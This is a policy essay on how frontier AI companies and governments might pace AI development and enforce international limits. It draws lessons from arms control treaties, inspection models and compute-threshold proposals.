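Frontier companies face the same problem, and in September 2026 their leaders described it openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, citing AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face incident. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it, not that companies should stop training.

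Within nine hours the leaders of the three other largest American developers had endorsed the idea, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their offers varied:

- Amodei committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that they get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.
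- Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access.
- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Two companies made a firm offer of access for evaluators, but the slowdown depended on others. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and their governments then to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He warned that if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before acting on safety, but he did not say how much it would slow down.

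If Amodei is right about that condition, the size of the lead matters a great deal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could match China's pace and spend the rest of its compute on safety. The argument is weaker if China can steal the results, and Parrack concedes that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state.

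Competition law is another obstacle. Rival companies that agree to slow down can look like a cartel, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let them discuss safety. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. Players in a stag hunt need to reassure one another that they will cooperate, but competition law may discourage these companies from talking.

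David Sacks, the former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. On 30 November Anthropic did so to a small extent. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that delay could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also postponed the first phase of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier company (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

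So Anthropic was prepared to wait less than a quarter as long alone as it would if its rivals had to wait too. This is the closest we have to a measurement of how much a company's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint, though a company may ask for more in a law than it expects to get. Going first may also hurt companies less than they fear. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

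Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The compliance condition supports Karpf. Evaluators raise the chance of catching a breach, but if the penalty is close to zero, that chance multiplied by the penalty is also close to zero. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, and perhaps a significant one for a company that markets itself on safety.

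### Managing breaches or punishing them

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei also ranked the agreements governments might reach by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest. These agreements probably need different kinds of enforcement, and scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about how much enforcement treaties need.

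Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments keep most of their treaty promises and seldom break one out of calculated self-interest. Breaches more often happen because the text is ambiguous, or because a government lacks the staff, money or control over its own companies to do what it promised. Some governments need more time. The Chayeses thought sanctions were costly and rarely effective. They preferred that the parties to a treaty report on what they do, settle disputes about the wording, help those who struggle to comply and press the laggards to explain themselves.

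George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was indeed high, but often because treaties required little. In their view, the important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves governments from what they would have done anyway. Governments usually gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs a larger penalty. Decades of compliance with shallow treaties are therefore weak evidence about whether reporting and advice would be enough for a deep one.

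For AI, each side is probably right about a different part of Amodei's ranking. Almost no allied government wants its companies to help people make biological weapons, so a breach of that ban would most likely come from weak safeguards or an unclear definition. Chayes and Chayes offer the better remedy for such breaches. Their approach also suits much of pre-release testing, since a small country may have no qualified testers and the parties may honestly disagree about when an updated model counts as a new one. But testing rules also need some penalty, because a company that skips a slow test can beat its rivals to market.

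The speed limit is different because a government that let its company skip a 90-day wait could gain a lead that compounds. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect cheating unless the penalty was heavy. This applies even more to a pause. A deliberate breach of a speed limit would be easy to pass off as a misunderstanding, because people could argue about when a model begins to "improve" its successor. The parties could test such an excuse by offering help and setting a deadline for compliance. A government that had misread the rule or lacked inspectors would have good reason to accept.

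### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

The largest attempt to answer the question with data is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022). Steven Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects quantitatively, and statistically pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

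Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Most treaties in other fields, including human rights, the environment and security, did not. The researchers compared treaty design features that negotiators can choose, and only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in these other fields more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, gives policymakers advice based on this finding.

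This partly supports Downs and his colleagues. But the review also found that successful treaties worked mainly through socialisation, as governments adopted the expectations of their peers, and less through slow legal processes. That is consistent with Chayes and Chayes's view. A penalty may work partly by showing that the parties take the rule seriously.

Governments choose which treaties include enforcement mechanisms, so the effect of those mechanisms is hard to isolate. Governments may accept penalties mostly where they already expect to comply, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. Negotiators may also add penalties to the treaties that most tempt governments to cheat, which would make penalties look less effective than they are. The 224 studies also cover a tiny share of the more than 250,000 treaties, chosen by what researchers could measure, and the effects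 of a treaty that prevents a rare disaster are hard to measure. The finding is a good reason to include penalties in an AI agreement, but it isn't a basis for deciding how large they should be.

### Why inspection can sink an agreement

A breach can be penalized only if someone detects it, and the obvious way to do that is to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states so often refuse because inspectors who see enough to reassure their own government may also see where to attack. This helps explain why rivals run expensive arms races when they should be able to do better by agreeing not to. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by giving the other side enough access.

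In their model one state could arm and the other watches it. When the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and G is how much better off the state would be with new weapons than if it were caught and punished. S, on the left side, is the total that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the most that the watching state can offer as a reward. The cheating state loses this reward if it succeeds, because everyone then sees its new weapons, or if the watching state detects the attempt earlier, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that states give to the next period.

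Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.2, G is 50, k is 1, S is 20 and δ is 0.9. The temptation is then 8, and the deal can hold only if τ, the chance of detection, is at least 31%. If spies and satellites provide only a 20% chance, the watching state needs inspectors. If inspectors raised the chance to 50%, the state that could arm would comply, but the watching state might learn so much that it would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The state that could arm foresees this and refuses to admit them.

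Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars and in the Cold War, most of the agreed limits covered weapons that states could monitor without inspectors. The theory still allows for arms control, and a War on the Rocks analysis of a broader range of agreements concluded that states can reach them even when relations are tense.

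Coe and Vaynman assume that successful cheating reveals itself, but a company could secretly use a forbidden AI model on its own servers for months. This makes the problem they describe worse. AI's civilian uses add another difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states want to curb military competition without giving up a technology's civilian value. The same chips in a data centre can serve a bank and an air force on the same day, so an inspector checking one training run might also see unrelated commercial or military work.

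### What changes between allies

Some of this is easier between allies. They do not expect to bomb each other's data centres, so an allied inspector is a smaller military risk than a Chinese one. Several allies also share intelligence, which could help them detect a breach without any inspection. The closest such arrangement is Five Eyes, whose members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the smaller members get much of their intelligence from American agencies, which are unlikely to volunteer evidence against an American company.

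Allies also deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose Canada and France play the prisoner's dilemma in the table every year, and one breach ends the cooperation for good. The government that cheats gains 1 point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Cheating is then worthwhile only for a government that values a point next year at less than a third of a point this year. Most allied governments value the future far more than that. Frontier AI may be an exception if a government believes that a single breach could give it a lasting lead, because the later years would then no longer matter much.

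Among allies, commercial rivalry replaces some of the military suspicion. A French official inside an American laboratory could learn training methods that would be very valuable to the French company Mistral. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position also favors whoever is ahead. Amodei recommended pacing partly because the United States could keep its lead, which appeals to Washington but is a drawback for Ottawa or Paris. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in Huamani and Chan's report that a handful of laboratories in one country would be setting the limits for everyone.

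Allies' dependence on the United States weakens enforcement the most, because allies that punished Washington would also hurt themselves. The Economist's *America Inc has a tight grip on allied governments* (2026) describes how the German state of Schleswig-Holstein spent two years moving some 30,000 civil servants from Microsoft's office tools to open-source alternatives, and has only now begun to replace Windows. The state was replacing fairly ordinary software and chose when to do it. A government that had to give up American frontier models in the middle of a dispute would find it much harder. Washington could cut an ally off with little harm to itself, so the same written penalty would deter Canada far more than it would deter the United States.

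## What happened when weapons treaties were broken

Several governments have secretly run weapons programmes in violation of their treaty commitments. Their treaty partners took between a few months and about fifteen years to discover the large programmes described below. The consequences depended heavily on whether the violator or one of its allies had a veto in the UN Security Council.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in Iraq and North Korea

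The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting civilian uranium or plutonium to bombs. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

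Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start. Inspectors visited its main nuclear site about twice a year to check the material that Iraq had declared, and in practice they looked at little else. During the 1980s Iraq built secret plants to enrich uranium and did some of the research in buildings at the same site that the inspectors never entered. Outsiders did not learn the scale of this work for almost ten years, and they learned it in 1991 only because Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. The inspectors dismantled the programme, and the sanctions that the Council had imposed over the invasion of Kuwait lasted until 2003.

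In 1997 the IAEA responded with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare far more, from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts, and must admit inspectors to undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The inspectors can also test dust for traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Before 1997 the agency mostly checked what governments chose to show it, and the AI testing institutes are in roughly the same position today.

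Detection worked much better in North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Within months, laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. In March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 1994 it froze its plutonium production in a deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors.

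The deal collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Security Council did not punish it for leaving. The Council first imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb and more than thirteen years after the agency had caught the discrepancy. The freeze probably delayed the bomb by several years, but sanctions have not made North Korea give it up.

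### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, was greatly expanding its biological weapons work at about the time the treaty took effect, using a civilian pharmaceutical agency called Biopreparat as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise.

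In 1989, about fifteen years after the Soviet Union began expanding its biological weapons programme, a senior scientist named Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Russia suffered no penalty. Britain and the United States arranged visits to some Russian sites, but these stopped within a few years.

Members of the convention then spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem.

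The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors visit declared stockpiles and chemical factories. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, though none has ever done so. The United States and Russia missed the final deadline of 2012 for destroying their stockpiles, the United States by eleven years, largely because safe destruction was slow, expensive and unpopular with people who lived nearby. The other members let them continue under closer reporting, much as Chayes and Chayes would have recommended. This worked, and by July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

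Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed about 90 people. Within days, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase without the Security Council's approval. That October, investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack, and within weeks Russia had vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

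No country has a veto in the OPCW, however. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff assign blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. That was a mild penalty for a massacre, but the members had found a way to reach a verdict that no single country could block.

### Leaving without breaking the rules

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The first three accepted total tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty had no inspectors, and any party could end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. In 1937, after the treaty had ended, it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

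Japan had left the naval treaty lawfully, so the other members had no breach to punish, but its advance notice gave them time to prepare. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty with an "escalator" clause, which let them exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did. In 1938 they raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles, and their visits ended in 2001 as planned. According to American officials, Russia began testing a forbidden missile in 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The Dutch research institute HCSS (2024) counts this among several treaty collapses,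 including that of the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, which the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The main penalty for the INF breach was that the United States regained the right to build such missiles, but Russia regained it too and no longer had to hide its own.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550 and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States responded by withholding data and refusing inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Donald Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).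 The United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

It has neither agreement so far. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the summit's declaration (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has always refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. Everyone had known for five years when the old limits would lapse, but the two governments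 still had nothing to replace them.

### How a withdrawal clause limits the penalty

Most modern weapons treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests", and let the member judge for itself whether they have. The NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions require about three months' notice, and the INF Treaty required six.

This limits how much any penalty can deter. The government in the earlier example would gain $10 billion by cheating but complied because it expected a $15 billion penalty. If leaving the agreement lawfully would cost it only $8 billion in lost benefits and goodwill, it could give notice, let the company go ahead openly and come out $2 billion better off. Raising the penalty for cheating to $100 billion would not stop it, because it would be leaving rather than cheating. Its partners would have to make leaving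 more expensive instead.

Western allies could make an AI treaty harder to leave by requiring a longer notice period, as in the naval treaty, or by offering benefits that a country must hand back when it leaves. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to demand its return from any country that quits the NPT. It also affirmed that such a country stays responsible for breaches it committed as a member. But a treaty that is too hard to leave may attract few members.

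Three months' notice of withdrawal would probably be too short for an AI treaty. A government could prepare for breakout, the rapid development of a forbidden capability, while still a member, and a company with its chips and data ready could complete much of a training run before the notice period ended.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA can cut off its technical help to a country that breaks the rules, but it cannot impose sanctions. Its inspectors report to the director general, who informs the 35-country Board of Governors. If a majority of those voting find that a country is not complying, the board tells it to fix the problem and reports it to the Security Council. The Council can then order sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise force. Either step needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are also the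 five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

Enforcement through the UN Security Council is slow even when nobody uses the veto. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December, more than four years after the plant was revealed. At the current pace of AI development, several generations of models could appear in that time.

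The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to block the return of sanctions. If one of the governments in the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

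The latest dispute shows how penalties can damage inspection. The IAEA's board again found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026)), and the United States joined in later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran replied that the attacks had caused its supposed non-compliance (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). This was the first such report in 20 years. The board made it because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites,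 according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

Within two weeks, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). They were still debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). If Iran leaves, the IAEA board's attempt at enforcement will have led to the loss of most of its legal authority over the country.

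The Security Council veto would be an even bigger obstacle for frontier AI. The United States and China host the leading developers, and each could block sanctions against itself, as could Britain and France. The Council could in principle punish Canada or South Korea, but they are much less likely to have the most dangerous model.

### How much difference the NPT made

CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that only North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in its first 50 years, and that no country succeeded in building nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is a good record, but most members may never have wanted nuclear weapons, and the compliance of a country like Ireland is little evidence of the treaty's strength.

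Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first used observable facts about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then paired cases that looked very similar, except that only one country had joined. If two countries have equally hostile neighbours and similar industries, but the one outside the treaty is more likely to seek the bomb, the treaty is a plausible reason for the difference.

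A country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a comparable member.

The weak point is that governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so two countries that look alike in the data may want very different things. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but warns that the treaty's true effect may be impossible to isolate. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Other forces also limited proliferation, such as American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons work. The treaty probably did reduce the spread of nuclear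 weapons, but the sixfold difference is best treated as a rough guide to how much.

### Treaties between unequal countries

Some people argue that a deal on AI has to wait until the parties are equally strong. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) writes that past arms control treaties succeeded because they regulated power between equals, citing the identical caps in New START and earlier treaties. He allows one exception for a country that accepts a worse position because it has concluded that it cannot win the race. He also reports that some American policymakers want to extend their lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate, from what he estimates is six to twelve months now.

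The NPT is a large counterexample, since it allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids more than 180 others from having them. The others accepted this in return for benefits such as civilian technology, confidence that their neighbours would stay unarmed and, for many, the protection of a nuclear ally. But the treaty hardly restrained the strongest countries. The combined American and Soviet arsenal grew by tens of thousands of warheads between 1970 and the mid-1980s. An AI agreement on the same pattern would stop countries like Canada and France from catching up but leave the leading American companies free to continue, even though they are the most likely to build something uncontrollable.

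The Washington Naval Treaty restrained even the United States, which had the industry to outbuild every other country. The United States opened the talks by offering to scrap 30 of its own large warships, finished or under construction. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% in exchange for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's telegrams and knew how far Japan would give way.

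Japan fits Mahmood's exception well, since its negotiators knew that they could not win a building race. But the exception is so broad that the rule covers few cases. Inequality seems to have affected how long the treaty lasted more than whether the parties could sign it. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal after twelve years, once the treaty's opponents had become dominant in the navy. If the United States used a two-year lead to force a lopsided AI deal on China, it might get a signature and then face the same resentment.

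### Which precedents resemble AI

Vaynman and Volpe offer a way to compare AI with these older technologies. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, asking how easily an outsider can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy have adopted it. If the uses look alike, other countries need closer inspection to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

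| | Limited to a few uses | Spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for limits | Warships and aircraft: limits that states checked through their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no limits |

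Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. By their measure, AI resembles biotechnology more than uranium, which makes the Soviet bioweapons programme the most worrying precedent.

A technology's place in the table can change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, and the talks failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like its space launch sites. The Americans stopped insisting on inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

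Something similar might happen with frontier AI, because an agreement could cover much less than AI as a whole. If a limit on large training runs applied to armies and companies alike, inspectors would only have to distinguish large training runs from other heavy computing, not military models from civilian ones. That is still difficult, and data centres would still hold many secrets. Baker and colleagues propose checking models and code by methods that keep them confidential, which would help protect those secrets, but many of the necessary devices do not yet exist.

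Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in the dead zone states should limit behaviour instead of capability, for example by forbidding certain attacks. They concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding late might be tolerable for a hacking operation, but it would be a poor defence against losing control of a model.

Limits on AI are harder to set and check than limits on nuclear material, though the two are often compared, partly because the IAEA is the best-known inspectorate in the world. The IAEA can measure a physical substance, and it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, then make any number of further copies. AI chips are easier to count, but better software lets a developer do more with the same number,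 so a quantity that is safe this year may be dangerous next year.

A limit on AI would also require its members to give up more than the NPT does. A country without nuclear weapons can still run nuclear power stations, so most NPT members gave up little income. A frontier model is itself the commercial product, so a government that held one back would lose tax revenue and perhaps medical discoveries as well as military power.

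The hardest difference to overcome may be that AI negotiators would have to agree on a limit while some of them still doubted that the danger was real. When governments negotiated the NPT, they had all seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city, and the treaty still did not enter into force until 25 years after Hiroshima.

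## Defining the limit: computing power, capability and conduct

The IAEA can weigh plutonium, but negotiators seeking to limit frontier AI would first have to choose what to measure. They could write a rule about the compute used to build a model, what the finished model can do, or how its developer behaves. Any of these rules can set a cap, which forbids whatever lies beyond a threshold, or a trigger, which imposes extra duties such as an outside evaluation. A cap needs a much better measure than a trigger because a misplaced cap stops harmless work or permits dangerous work, while a misplaced trigger results in some needless paperwork or a missed test.

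### Counting operations

Compute is the easiest to measure, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Take a cluster of 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of their capacity. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

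Inspectors could check this figure against the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 400 billion weights that reads 13 trillion fragments also needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the two figures are far apart, the developer has left something out.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above it | Time the example cluster needs |
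|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | 10²⁴ | Ban | 3 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | 29 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | 289 days |

The example run uses three times the EU's threshold and thirty times the cap in the draft treaty, which is intended to prevent superintelligence. A developer can contest the EU's presumption by showing that its model is less capable than expected for the compute used.

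In all three cases the developer counts the operations, and outsiders can check the count only by tracking chips and inspecting data centres. A text that leaves "operation" undefined could also lead to disputes over a factor of two, because an H100 chip does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP loosens quickly:

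| Years after the parties set the cap | What 10²⁵ FLOP achieves, in terms of the first year's methods | Cap that would keep performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²³ |

The cap becomes ten times looser in about 27 months, or in 17 at the fast end of the range. Even the strict draft treaty has this problem. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could probably now build a better model without crossing the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

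The estimate is based on models from before 2024, and the pace may have increased since. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that AI systems that do algorithmic research may speed up this progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also said that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than its rivals'.

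In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that limit compute, which assume that clusters too small to monitor are also too small to be dangerous. A reply pointed out that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more compute. In that case, a cap at 10²⁶ would still restrict the very best models, but not those of a developer a few months behind.

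### What a cap on one training run leaves out

Some of the most productive uses of compute fall outside a single training run. One is reinforcement learning, the second phase of training, in which a developer can return to the same base model repeatedly while keeping each round well below the cap. The EU's law addresses this by adding up all the compute meant to improve a model before deployment. The draft treaty sets a separate, lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for training after the first phase.

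Neither counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88% with the same training but about 172 times as much compute for answering. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on the first phase of training, but accept that future agreements may also have to cover later phases and the compute used for answering.

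Copying a stronger model takes even less computing power. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with an open model of 32 billion weights from Alibaba. After training on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1, the small model solved 73% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%. Alibaba had trained its series of models on up to 18 trillion fragments of text, so by the six-operations rule, training the base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it on R1's answers added very little.

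A rule can count the compute used to generate training data, as the EU's does. But a developer that quietly trains its model on answers from a rival's service doesn't know how much compute went into producing them and doesn't want to report it. Distillation of this kind therefore weakens a compute cap more for developers that are behind than for the leader, which has no stronger model to copy.

### The perplexity proposal

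On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

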